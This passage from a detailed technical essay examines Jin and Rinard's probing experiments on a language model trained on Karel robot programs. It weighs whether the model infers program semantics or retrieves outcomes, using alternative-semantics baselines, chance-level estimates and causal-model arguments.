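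Chance does not directly explain why the scores for past states were also lower, since the model had already read all the instructions that led to them. A possible reason is that the random programs contain more deep states, where all three probes predict direction and position less accurately. If lengths from 1 to 10 are equally common, depths 9 and 10 should make up about 4% and 2% of the states in random programs, but each makes up less than 1% in the model's own programs. A fair comparison would match the states by depth, but the published one pools them.

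It is also doubtful that retrieval would favour the random programs. A model that relied on retrieval might tend to write programs it had memorised, and would then have more to retrieve when writing its own programs than when given random ones. The results also changed during training, and until the start of the last phase, the linear probe read past and future states more accurately on the random programs. Jin and Rinard describe the experiment as preliminary, and the case against the retrieval hypothesis is better made without it.

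### Inferred, but also retrieved

Jin and Rinard title this part of their paper "Semantics are inferred, not retrieved", but they argue for a weaker claim. They conclude that retrieval cannot account for all of the semantic content, and that the model must generalise over the semantics to some degree. They accept that some retrieval occurs, and say that it coexists with semantics in the model's hidden states.

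The evidence supports the weaker conclusion, provided that neither guessing nor the probe's own learning explains the accuracy at unseen depths. That conclusion leaves open how much of the score at depth 6 and beyond comes from recall. The 8.4-point jump in the linear probe's accuracy for direction gives a rough idea, but only for that feature and that probe. Jin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, draws a broader conclusion from this line of experiments, that language models can infer the hidden variables behind their training text, but a model with that ability can still retrieve an answer when it has one stored.

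## Could the probe, not the model, have learned the semantics?

The model's training data never included the result of a program shorter than six instructions, but the probe's did. Jin and Rinard trained each probe on the correct program states at every depth, and tuned the training until accuracy had almost stopped improving, so the probe had plenty of opportunity to learn what `turnRight` does. If it did, good accuracy at depths 1 to 5 would rule out recall as the explanation, but would not show that the model had generalised.

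### A record of the instructions

Under the syntactic record hypothesis, the hidden state holds the starting grids and the instructions so far, much as the text does, and the probe learns to carry out the instructions. In an interview with MIT News, Jin compared the probe to a forensics analyst who is given a pile of data and asked for the robot's movements. The analyst finds them, but perhaps only by extracting the raw instructions from the data and following them.

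The hypothesis requires the model to keep a record of the instructions it has written and the probe to interpret that record. The model probably keeps some kind of record, because it can hardly choose the next instruction without one. Interpreting the record would be hard for the linear probe, because it computes a weighted sum, which adds up the contribution of each instruction separately. Whether `move` takes the robot north or east depends on the turns before it. The one-layer and two-layer probes can represent this kind of dependence.

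Measuring how much information the hidden state contains would not show whether the model or the probe learned the semantics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proves that a model's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself, because the model computes the representation from the sentence. The paper also argues that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding the answer.

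Pimentel and colleagues' result also applies to Karel. The starting grid and the instructions determine every state up to that point, so a perfect record of them already contains all the information about those states. A probe can still find that information easier or harder to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition. Jin and Rinard avoid having to define it by comparing two sets of answers that should be about equally easy to work out from a record of the instructions, and checking whether the probe does better on one of them.

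### Why random labels do not help

Researchers usually separate a probe's contribution from the model's with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they cut the extra layer of their more flexible probe from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

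For Karel, a control task would assign random features to each program state. Under any real semantics, the state after `turnRight turnRight` follows from the state after `turnRight` by a fixed rule. Random features would break that link, so even a probe with a perfect record of the program could only memorise the label of each state, and it would do badly whether or not the model had learned the semantics. A large gap in accuracy between the real and random labels would therefore be consistent with either the model or the probe having learned the semantics, which is why Jin and Rinard reject this kind of control.

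Control tasks also have a problem in their original setting. The reasoning behind them is that a representation cannot contain anything about random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this and found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probe used representations from a model with random weights, so the score depended on the representation as well as the probe.

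Programs allow a different kind of control, which is to redefine a command. It is easy to say what a program would do if `turnRight` meant "turn left". Ordinary language is harder to redefine in this way. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb, and the question has no clear answer.

### The same hidden states with new meanings

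Jin and Rinard define two alternative semantics, which they call flip and adversarial. Each one reassigns what the instructions do:

| Instruction in the program | Effect under flip | Effect under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | moves forward (unchanged) | turns left |
| `turnLeft` | turns right | turns right |
| `turnRight` | turns left | moves forward |
| `putMarker` | adds a marker (unchanged) | turns left |
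| `pickMarker` | removes a marker (unchanged) | turns right |

The test then has four steps:

1. Take the programs that the model wrote and the hidden states it computed while writing them.
2. Run each program again from the same starting grid, but with the reassigned instructions, to get a new trace.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind to predict the new program states from the old hidden states.
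4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. The difference is the excess.

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `move turnRight move`. Under the original semantics, it ends up one square north and one square east of where it started, facing east. Under flip, it ends up one square north and one square west, facing west. Under adversarial, it turns left, moves one square west, turns left again and ends up facing south. The hidden states are the same in all three cases, because the model isn't retrained and the program text doesn't change.

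If the hidden state contains only a list of grids and instructions, a new probe should be able to learn the altered meanings as well as the original probe learned the real ones, and the excess should be about zero. If the hidden state contains the real program states, the original probe's task is easier, because the new probe has to translate those states or compute the answer some other way. Jin calls the world with the altered meanings "Bizarro World".

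### The results

For the current state at the end of training, semantic content was as follows (the excess can be 0.1 off because of rounding):

| | Linear | One-layer | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original semantics | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Flip | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Excess over flip | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |
| Excess over adversarial | 10.1 | 12.4 | 6.2 |

The original semantics scored higher in every comparison, including those for the two earlier and two later states, where it led flip by 1.4 to 5.9 points and adversarial by 2.3 to 13.4. Jin and Rinard conclude that the probes cannot have learned all of the semantics themselves.

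They support this with regressions showing that the excess grew along with generative accuracy over the second half of training. For the current state, the relationship was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons, all except the two-layer probe under the adversarial semantics (R² = 25.2%, p = 0.169). These regressions have the same weakness as the earlier ones, since they use a few snapshots of a single network.

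The size of the final differences is more informative. With 10,000 test specifications, the sampling error of each score should be less than half a point, so even a difference of 1.7 points is unlikely to come from the choice of test specifications. Jin and Rinard do not report how much the scores vary between training runs of the same kind of probe.

MIT News overstates the result when it describes the new probe as unable to interpret the model under the altered meanings. The two-layer probe scored 80.6 under the flip semantics. It also did well under the adversarial semantics when the text already contained all the relevant instructions, scoring 82.5 one instruction back, compared with 85.6 for the original semantics.

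It would be odd for the model to compute adversarial states, which have no bearing on the text it was trained on, so the two-layer probe must be computing them. It cannot do so from the robot's real direction and position alone. For example, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` both leave the robot's position and direction unchanged, but under the adversarial semantics they turn it in opposite directions. The probe needs more information, and the simplest candidate is a record of the instructions.

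Both things the syntactic record hypothesis requires probably exist, at least for the two-layer probe. This is a problem for the argument from unseen depths, which relies most on that probe. Hewitt and Liang would advise a much smaller one. Jin and Rinard keep the large probes and argue that the comparison with alternative semantics makes them safe to use. The comparison does help identify the model's contribution, but that contribution is only the part of the score that exceeds the score for the alternative semantics.

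The flip results also weaken the evidence from the correlation between semantic content and generative accuracy. With the one-layer probe, semantic content tracked generative accuracy as closely under flip (R² of 90.3%) as under the original semantics (88.6%). A rising score could therefore mean that the hidden states contain a better record of the instructions, or that they contain real program states from which the probe can compute the flipped ones. It does not by itself establish that the model was learning what the instructions mean.

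### Is flip too similar to the original?

Flip is a fair comparison in one important respect, because it has the same mix of instructions as the original semantics. Two turn the robot, one moves it and two do neither. Both versions should therefore be about equally hard for a probe that had to interpret a bare record. However, the model writes its programs to solve the real task, so under flip the robot might run into obstacles more often, which would make its path harder to predict.

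But flipped states are also easy to derive from real ones. If the four directions are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise, then

flipped direction = 2 × starting direction − real direction (mod 4).

Flip swaps east and west if the robot started out facing north or south, and swaps north and south if it started out facing east or west. The starting direction is in the prompt, so a model that tracks the real direction gives the probe nearly everything it needs to work out the flipped one. Position works similarly, because the robot's flipped path is the mirror image of its real one as long as nothing blocks the robot.

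We would therefore expect a small excess even if the model tracked every state perfectly. The differences between the probes fit this explanation, since the excess is largest for the linear probe, which has trouble combining the real direction with the starting direction, and smallest for the two-layer probe, which can combine them easily. The linear probe's excess of 5.9 points is the better evidence against a bare record, because it is larger and because this probe is least able to interpret instructions itself.

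Jin and Rinard also point to the babbling phase, when semantic content looked high but the excess over flip was close to zero. They take this as a sign that the comparison filters out what the probe learns by itself. About 20% of the way through training, though, the model wrote the same program, nine `pickMarker` instructions, for every specification. Flip leaves `pickMarker` unchanged, so the original and flipped labels were identical and the excess at that point had to be about zero.

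### Is adversarial simply harder?

The adversarial semantics avoid the problem of similarity but may make the task harder. Only one of the five instructions leaves the robot's direction unchanged, compared with three in the original semantics. The two marker instructions, which originally had no effect on the features that the probes predict, now turn the robot. As *Latent Causal Probing* acknowledges, accuracy could therefore fall because the task is harder and not because of anything the model has learned.

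Suppose that all five instructions are equally common in random programs, and that someone knows the starting direction and the depth but none of the instructions. After one instruction, their best guess about the direction would be right 60% of the time under the original semantics and 40% under the adversarial semantics. After three instructions, the figures would be 36% and 30%, and after five, 29% and 27%. By this estimate, which is not in either paper, the direction is easier to guess under the original semantics, mainly at shallow depths.

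It also matters more when the probe has to predict the effect of an instruction that the model hasn't written yet. If a probe can't tell what comes next, "no change in direction" is a good bet under the original semantics and a bad one under adversarial. The two-layer probe shows the pattern that this would produce:

| Program state to predict | Excess over adversarial, two-layer probe |
|---|---|
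| Two instructions back | 2.3 |
| One instruction back | 3.2 |
| Current | 6.2 |
| One instruction ahead | 9.5 |
| Two instructions ahead | 11.6 |

Much of the 6.2 points for the current state may therefore come from the harder task. The other two probes do not show such a steep rise, and with the one-layer probe the excess is already 9.0 points two instructions back. This could be because the model tracks the real states, but a small probe would also do worse with four kinds of turn than with two.

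The marker instructions raise a further problem, because a model might record turns and moves accurately but markers only imprecisely. A probe could use that record to work out the original states but not the adversarial ones, so an incomplete record could produce an excess even if it was purely syntactic. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard permute only the three non-marker instructions, to meet a formal condition for a fair baseline, and still find an excess.

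### Why this test cannot exclude retrieval by itself

A positive excess counts against a bare record of the instructions but not against retrieval, because a recalled outcome also follows the instructions' real meanings. Good accuracy at unseen depths counts against retrieval but not against a bare record. If the two tests use different states, a model could pass both without having learned what any instruction does. Suppose that a model keeps a record of the instructions at every depth and also recalls outcomes at depth 6 and beyond. The probe could interpret the record at depths 1 to 5, which would give good accuracy where recall is impossible. The recalled outcomes at greater depths would then produce a positive excess in the overall average.

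To exclude this combination, one needs to look at the excess at unseen depths. The table shows what each explanation predicts, leaving aside differences in difficulty:

| What the hidden states contain | Accuracy at depths 1–5 | Excess at depths 1–5 | Excess from depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled outcomes only | No better than guessing | None | Positive |
| A record of instructions only | Good | None | None |
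| A record and recalled outcomes | Good | None | Positive |
| Program states that the model tracks | Good | Positive | Positive |

### The excess at each depth

Jin and Rinard plot the excess separately for each depth throughout training. During the middle phase, when the model was learning syntax, the excess over both alternatives was around zero at all depths. By the end of training it had become positive, including at depths the model had not been trained on. The excess over flip was then close to zero at depth 1, increased with depth up to depth 5, and shrank at greater depths.

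The growth from depth 1 to depth 5 makes sense if the model tracks states, because flip and the original semantics give more similar answers for short programs. The next table gives estimates (not from the paper) of how often their labels differ, again for random programs with equally common instructions and no obstacles or walls.

| Depth | Direction labels differ | Position labels differ |
|---|---|---|
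| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 48% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 23% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |

After one instruction, the two versions always give the same position, and they give different directions only if the instruction was a turn. An excess near zero at depth 1 is therefore not evidence that the model learned nothing.

A record combined with recalled outcomes would produce no excess over flip up to depth 5 and a jump at depth 6. Jin and Rinard found the reverse, a positive excess up to depth 5 that then shrank. They note that the excess should have been greater beyond depth 5 if the probe was relying on recalled states. The shrinkage is not due to the labels becoming more similar, since by the same estimate position labels differ 36% of the time at depth 6. It might partly reflect the unusual programs that reach such depths, so the positive excess before depth 6 is stronger evidence than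 the later decline.

The results over time also help answer the objection that the adversarial case is simply harder. If difficulty explained the whole excess, the excess should have appeared during the middle phase too, but it was around zero then. This isn't a complete answer, because the model was writing different programs at that point, and the extra difficulty may matter more once the hidden states contain enough information to trace a program.

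Taken at face value, the excess at unseen depths counts against both hypotheses and their combination. Flip provides the cleaner evidence because it is no harder to interpret than the original, but the effect is small and has another possible explanation. The prompt contains output grids that show where the robot ends up under the real semantics, which could make the original states easier to predict than the flipped ones. When Jin and Rinard blanked out those grids and used random programs, the excess over flip for the current state fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 points. *Latent Causal Probing* also withheld the outputs, and when it swapped only the two turns, the excess was essentially noise around zero.

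## How much could be guessed, or copied from the prompt?

Jin and Rinard call the probes' accuracy at unseen depths non-trivial, but they give no chance level for each depth. After one or two instructions the robot has usually changed very little, so a probe that ignored the program and always predicted no change from the start would often be right. The chance levels below are calculations of how often this would happen, not published figures. They assume that all five instructions are equally likely at every step, as they seem to be in the random programs behind the specifications.

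### Guessing that nothing has changed

Three of the five instructions leave the robot's direction alone, one turns it left and one turns it right. After n instructions, the chance that it faces the way it started is

(1 + 2 × 0.6^n + 0.2^n) / 4.

The formula follows from two facts. The chance that the robot faces forwards or backwards is (1 + 0.2^n)/2, because this happens only after an even number of turns. The chance that it faces forwards minus the chance that it faces backwards is 0.6^n, because a robot facing sideways is equally likely to turn either way. Adding these two values and halving the result gives the formula. The chance that the robot faces forwards is 60% after one instruction, falls to 29% by the fifth and approaches 25%.

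The position probes predict the robot's offset from its starting square, so "has not moved" is a possible guess on any grid. This guess is right whenever the program so far contains no `move`, which has probability 0.8^n at depth n. That is 80% at depth 1 and 33% at depth 5, compared with the linear probe's 85.0% and 60.1%. The guess's success rates are minimums, because the robot also stays put when something blocks it.

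How often that happens depends on the obstacles, and Jin and Rinard do not report how often the robot faces one. The probes' own scores give a rough limit. Any trained probe should at least learn to give the more common answer every time, so that answer is probably right no more often than the linear probe is, which is 73% to 76% of the time. The robot must then face an obstacle in about a quarter of states or more. If a quarter of all `move` instructions fail, "has not moved" is right 85% of the time at depth 1, which is exactly the linear probe's score, and about 44% at depth 5. (The second figure could be as high as 50% if a robot that is stuck tends to stay stuck.)

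The table compares the probes with these guesses, in percentage points. The guess for position assumes that a quarter of moves fail.

| Depth | Direction: guess | Linear probe's lead | Two-layer probe's lead | Position: guess | Linear probe's lead | Two-layer probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −13 | 29 | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 44 | 4 | 43 | 72 | −1 | 13 |
| 3 | 36 | 14 | 51 | 61 | 3 | 19 |
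| 4 | 32 | 19 | 56 | 52 | 9 | 25 |
| 5 | 29 | 23 | 58 | 44 | 16 | 31 |

A probe can do worse than the guess because the guess uses the starting direction, which the probe has to extract from the hidden state. A guess made without the starting direction would be right only 25% of the time. The linear probe's 46.7% accuracy at depth 1 therefore shows that the hidden state contains some information about direction, but not that the model has computed the effect of an instruction.

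The results for obstacles add little evidence. At unseen depths, the two-layer probe is only 4 to 6 points more accurate than the linear probe, which may just be predicting the most common answer.

### Does the model write random programs?

The probes' accuracies come from programs that the model wrote, which may be easier to guess than random ones. In the 2023 version, the difference was small for direction. Jin and Rinard measured 62.2% for the best guess one instruction ahead and 40.7% for two, close to the formula's 60% and 44%.

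The 2024 model's programs seem to change the state less often. When Jin and Rinard predicted that the true current state would stay the same, they got a semantic content of 83.9 one instruction ahead and 75.6 two ahead. With random instructions, the same prediction would score only about 80 and 68, even if the obstacle feature never changed. Guessing at unseen depths was therefore probably easier than it appears from the table.

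This matters much more for the linear probe than for the others. If 85% of the model's instructions left the direction unchanged, instead of 60%, guessing "same direction as at the start" would be right 51% of the time at depth 5, and the linear probe's lead would disappear. For that guess to match the one-layer probe's 79.7%, about 95% of instructions would have to leave the direction unchanged, and about 97% to match the two-layer probe's 87.1%. A model that turned the robot so rarely could hardly solve 92.4% of its specifications, since random programs turn it at 40% of steps.

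### The answer may be in the prompt

A guess based only on the starting state ignores the output grids, which are the other half of the specification. If the model writes a correct program of three instructions, the state at depth 3 is the output grid in its prompt. The training text never gave that program's result, but the model could copy the robot's direction and position from the prompt without knowing what any instruction does.

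Exact copying works only for the last state of a program. If programs of 1 to 10 instructions are equally common, one in six of the programs that reach depth 5 end there. The share is probably higher, because the model tends to write short programs. But copying and guessing together would give the two-layer probe's 87.1% for direction only if about four in five ended at depth 5. About one in three would be enough to give the linear probe's 51.5%.

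The output grid also gives clues to the states just before it. By the same formula as before, the robot faces its final direction 60% of the time with one instruction left to run, and 44% of the time with two left. A probe could learn to place the robot between its start and its end. Deeper states tend to be nearer the end of the program, so this would help explain why the linear probe becomes more accurate for direction between depths 1 and 5, while guessing from the start becomes less accurate.

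### Hiding the outputs

Jin and Rinard ran an experiment that removes this source of information, although they present it as a test of whether the model can interpret a program from its inputs alone. They replaced every output in the specification with an empty grid. This left the model with no task to solve, so they made it process the random program used to create the specification and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. The model had never seen a specification without outputs, and they warn that its hidden states might not be coherent.

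The table shows semantic content with the outputs hidden. The figures in brackets are the changes from the main experiment, in which the outputs were visible and the model wrote its own programs.

| Program state to predict | Linear | One-layer | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instructions back | 57.7 (−6.5) | 77.3 (−5.5) | 81.6 (−3.8) |
| One instruction back | 60.5 (−3.9) | 79.8 (−3.8) | 82.5 (−3.1) |
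| Current | 54.6 (−8.6) | 62.3 (−16.8) | 63.8 (−18.5) |
| One instruction ahead | 52.4 (−8.7) | 55.3 (−19.8) | 56.7 (−22.5) |
| Two instructions ahead | 51.7 (−8.4) | 52.9 (−19.6) | 53.9 (−23.4) |

The state one instruction back is the fairest test because it doesn't depend on the next token. Hiding the outputs lowers the score there by only 3 to 4 points, and some of that loss may come from the switch to random programs. Copying can therefore explain little of what the probes recover about the past. The large drops further down the table are unsurprising because the next instruction of a random program is even harder to predict when the target is hidden.

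These scores combine all depths, but most of the states are at unseen depths. If lengths from 1 to 10 are equally common, then of every 55 states one instruction back, 10 are the starting grid, 35 are at depths 1 to 5 and 10 are at depths 6 to 9. Even if the two-layer probe were always right about the starting grid and the deeper states, it would need a semantic content of about 72 at depths 1 to 5 to reach 82.5 overall. The one-layer probe would need about 68. Guessing would score about 60 at those depths. The formulas suit this experiment better than the main one because the programs here really are random, though the share of failed moves is still an estimate.

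The linear probe's 60.5 is no better than that guess. The probe may recover something without the outputs, but its accuracy alone is not evidence that the model tracks the robot.

### The excess without the outputs

Hiding the outputs also makes the comparison with alternative semantics fairer, because the prompt no longer hints at the real meanings. Jin and Rinard later acknowledged in *Latent Causal Probing* that such hints were a flaw in the original comparison. For the input-only experiment, they give the linear probe's excess by depth, for the state one instruction back:

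| Depth | Over flip: direction | Over flip: all features | Over adversarial: direction | Over adversarial: position | Over adversarial: obstacle | Over adversarial: all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unseen) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 (unseen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 (unseen) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 4.3 | −0.1 | 11.6 |
| 4 (unseen) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 4.8 | −0.2 | 11.6 |
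| 5 (unseen) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.1 | 4.5 | −0.1 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that retrieval cannot explain all of the difference, because the original semantics score higher in almost every comparison at unseen depths. The pattern across depths supports their conclusion. The original semantics' margin over the adversarial semantics is larger at depths 2 to 5 than at any later depth, and retrieval would produce the reverse.

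Some of that excess arises because the robot turns more often under the adversarial semantics, which makes the labels harder to guess. At depth 1, the original semantics have a 20-point advantage in guessing, which more than accounts for the excess of 9.3. From depth 2 to depth 5, the advantage shrinks from 8 points to 2 while the excess is between 16 and 25, so guessing explains only a small part of it. The adversarial labels could still be harder to work out from a record of the instructions.

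For position, guessing that the robot has not moved works about equally well under either semantics, because one instruction in five moves the robot in both. The excess of 3.6 to 4.8 points at depths 2 to 5 therefore needs another explanation, though the robot's path once it moves is harder to predict under the adversarial semantics. For obstacles, there is no excess at depths 3 to 5, as expected if the linear probe was giving the more common answer.

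The comparison with flip, which is no harder than the original, gives much weaker results. The overall excess at unseen depths ranges from −0.1 to 1.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from direction. The 3.1 points at depth 5 are about three times the sampling error if the test data contain one state from each of roughly 5,000 programs. Most of the smaller differences could be noise. With the two-layer probe, the excess over flip for the state one instruction back is 0.1 points, compared with 1.7 in the main experiment.

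Jin and Rinard hid the outputs and switched to random programs at the same time, so either change could explain this drop. The visible outputs may have produced most of the original excess over flip. Or the model may prepare its hidden states differently when it writes its own programs, in which case the switch to random programs caused the drop. Jin and Rinard also probed random programs with the outputs visible, but did not report those probes' results under flip, which would help to separate the two effects.

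*Latent Causal Probing* provides a better comparison. Jin and Rinard replaced the outputs with a copy of the starting grid and again used random programs. In one variant, they swapped the meanings of `move` and `turnLeft` and left the other three instructions alone. The mix of instructions stays the same, so guessing is equally easy under both semantics, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer under either. Unlike swapping the two turns, this swap doesn't just mirror the robot's path. The excess was positive for all three probes, including at depths whose outcomes the training text never gave, and was nearly identical to the excess from permuting all three instructions.

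### Which results still count

The strongest evidence that guessing cannot explain the probes' success comes from the one-layer and two-layer probes' results for direction at depths 3 to 5, followed by their results for position at depths 4 and 5. Results at depth 1 and for obstacles add almost no evidence. The input-only experiment makes copying an unlikely explanation for these two probes' scores on past states, but Jin and Rinard tabulate its results by depth only for the linear probe, and only as an excess. A table of the two-layer probe's accuracy for each feature at depths 3 to 5, with the outputs hidden, would settle the question of copying more directly than the estimate of 72.

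Even that table would not show whether the model or the probe had worked out the states. With the outputs hidden, the two-layer probe scores 82.5 under the real meanings and 82.4 under flip, so its high accuracy could come from the model only recording the instructions and the probe interpreting them. The evidence that the model does more than record them comes from the probe scoring higher under the real meanings than under adversarial, and from the swap of `move` and `turnLeft`.

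## Does what the model learned from seen states carry over to unseen ones?

The probes described so far had an advantage over the model because their training data included the correct states at depths 1 to 5. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard remove this advantage by training a probe only at depths whose outcomes appear in the model's training text, then testing it at depths whose outcomes never do. If the probe still works, and has not learned to run programs itself, the model must represent unseen states in much the same form as seen ones.

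### The robot's run as a causal model

A structural causal model is a diagram of which variables cause which, together with a rule for computing each variable from its causes. For Karel, the variables are the starting grid s_0, the instructions p_1 to p_n, and the grids s_1 to s_n that follow. Arrows run from s_(i−1) and p_i to s_i, because each grid depends on the grid before it and the instruction just carried out. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. For example, there is no arrow from p_7 to s_6 because an instruction can't affect the grid that came before it.

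The starting grid and the instructions are exogenous, meaning the diagram doesn't show where they come from. The training text includes the starting grid, the instructions and the final grid, but not the grids in between, which are latent.

Different rules can produce the same text. Jin and Rinard imagine that `putMarker` makes the robot jump to a random square, and that `turnRight` brings it back, puts down a marker and then turns it right. Someone who had seen only one program, in which `turnRight` followed `putMarker`, could not rule this out, even though the grid after `putMarker` would be different from the one under the real rules. A latent state is *bound* if all the sets of rules that fit the training text agree about it, and *free* otherwise.

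Jin and Rinard classify the states at depths 6 to 10 as bound, because the text shows such states as the final grids of complete programs. States at depths 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 are free. Depths 11 to 15 occur because the test programs have up to 15 instructions.

### What the training text leaves open

The full training text rules out the jumping robot, because many programs end in `putMarker` and their final grids show the robot where it should be. Other alternatives are still consistent with the text if the rules can change from step to step. Jin and Rinard allow this, because they consider every acyclic causal model over these variables.

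The following example is not in their paper. Suppose the first instruction has its usual effect and then turns the robot 180 degrees. In steps 2 to 5, turns work as usual but `move` takes the robot backwards. At step 6 the robot turns 180 degrees again before carrying out the instruction normally. The robot faces the wrong way at depths 1 to 5, but every grid from depth 6 onwards is the same as under the usual rules, so nobody could detect the difference from text made up of programs of six or more instructions.

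To rule this out, one has to assume that an instruction means the same thing at every step. With that assumption, the outcomes of long programs are enough to work out the short ones:

1. Take a six-instruction program and its final grid. Repeating `turnLeft turnRight` three times, for example, leaves the robot as it started.
2. Add `move` to the end and run the longer program from the same starting grid. If nothing is in the way, the final grid shows the robot one square further forward.
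3. The difference between the two final grids is the effect of `move` at step 7.
4. If `move` has the same effect at step 1, this is also the outcome of the program `move`.
5. Doing the same for every instruction and starting grid gives the full set of rules, from which any trace follows.

(Markers take more work because the robot hides the ones underneath it, but the features that the probes predict don't depend on them.)

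The real training text would rarely contain two programs matched this closely, so the model would have to infer the rules from examples that differ in both grid and program. It would still need to treat an instruction at step 1 like the same instruction at step 7. A transformer, the type of network used here, may do this easily because it applies the same parameters at every token. But it also receives information about each token's position, so it could in principle treat early instructions differently.

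The text therefore contains evidence relevant to a free state, because it has plenty of evidence about what `move` does. But applying that evidence to the first five steps requires an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the text.

### Four ways to train and test a probe

With two kinds of state, there are four ways to train and test a probe:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Jin and Rinard's name |
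|---|---|---|
| Bound states | Bound states | Deductive knowledge |
| Bound states | Free states | Inductive bias |
| Free states | Bound states | Deductive bias |
| Free states | Free states | Inductive knowledge |

Training a probe on one kind of state and testing it on the other measures whether what it learned carries over, whereas training and testing on the same kind measures how much the probe can extract about states of that kind.

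The bound-to-free test bears most directly on retrieval. If a model's hidden states represented the robot as facing backwards at depths 1 to 5, as in the example above, a probe trained on those depths would learn to reverse the direction and would score just as well. But a probe trained on depths 6 to 10 would get the direction wrong at every unseen depth. Researchers have to train a probe on one kind of state and test it on the other to find out whether the model represents both in the same way.

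The test also helps if the model records instructions at every depth and recalls outcomes from depth 6 onward. A probe trained on bound states could learn to read the recalled outcomes, but there would be none at depths 1 to 5. It could instead learn to interpret the record, which would be there at every depth, so good accuracy on free states isn't enough, and Jin and Rinard still have to subtract what the probe can do alone.

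They used random programs and hid the outputs. They also recorded each hidden state only after the model had read an instruction, so the probe never had to predict what came next.

### When is a baseline fair?

Let M be the real rules and M′ a set of alternative rules. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's expected accuracy when the language model has learned from text generated under rules A, and the probe is trained and tested on states generated under rules B. Jin and Rinard define the model's contribution as

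acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

They call this the necessary indirect effect. The probe has the same task in both terms, and only the language model's training text differs. Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model on text from a world with different rules. That would take another eight days for this model and would be prohibitively expensive for a large one. It is much cheaper to measure the excess,

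acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′),

which needs only a second probe.

The excess can stand in for the model's contribution if M′ is a *valid baseline*, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The alternative states must be at least as easy to probe as the real ones, whether the language model has learned the rules that the probe is tested on or the other set.

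Proposition 3.2 in the paper states that if M′ is a valid baseline and the excess is positive, the necessary indirect effect is positive too, whichever set of rules counts as the real one. The proof is short. Since acc(M′, M) is no larger than acc(M, M′), subtracting it from acc(M, M) leaves at least as much as the excess. With the roles of the two worlds exchanged, the effect is acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′). This is also at least as large as the excess, because acc(M′, M′) is no smaller than acc(M, M). (The published proof also claims that the first effect can't be larger than the second. This doesn't follow from the conditions, but the proposition doesn't need it.)

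In the main baseline, `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it forward and `move` turns it right. The marker instructions keep their meanings. Random programs use the three permuted words equally often, so text from the alternative world is the original text with those words exchanged. Neither version should be easier to learn for a network that starts from random weights. Jin and Rinard call the two worlds "clearly symmetric" and conclude that both conditions hold. They don't mention that the second condition also requires left and right to be interchangeable. This is required because the permutation that restores the original meanings is the mirror image of the one that changed them.

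A useful baseline must also change the text. If two sets of rules generate identical text, training on either produces the same language model, so the difference between the two is zero. Random labels fail because they change what the probe has to predict but not the language model's text.

Jin and Rinard say their own earlier baselines were not valid by this standard. They had not checked the two conditions, and the adversarial semantics may fail them because of their extra turns. The hints in the visible output grids were a separate problem, which also affected flip.

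### Positive results, but a smaller share for unseen states

By the end of training, all three probes had a positive corrected score (the excess over the main baseline) in all four tests. Jin and Rinard give approximate percentages for the two larger probes when trained and tested on the same kind of state. The last column of the table is the raw accuracy minus the corrected score, which equals the accuracy of the same type of probe under the permuted meanings.

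| Test | Probe | Raw accuracy | Corrected score | Accuracy under permuted meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to bound | One-layer | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Bound to bound | Two-layer | 51 | 15 | 36 |
| Free to free | One-layer | 52 | 4 | 48 |
| Free to free | Two-layer | 58 | 7 | 51 |

These accuracies are far below the semantic content of about 80 that the same two probes reached when Jin and Rinard hid the outputs in their earlier experiment. *Latent Causal Probing* doesn't specify how it combines direction, position and obstacles, but it may count a state as correct only if all three are correct. If a probe is right about each feature 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 51% of the time, which would explain the gap.

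Raw accuracy is higher on free states than on bound states, but the corrected score is much lower. On free states, the two-layer probe reaches 58% with the real meanings and 51% with permuted meanings, which the model had no reason to learn. On this measure, only about an eighth of the probe's raw accuracy on free states depends on the model having learned the real rules, compared with about three tenths on bound states.

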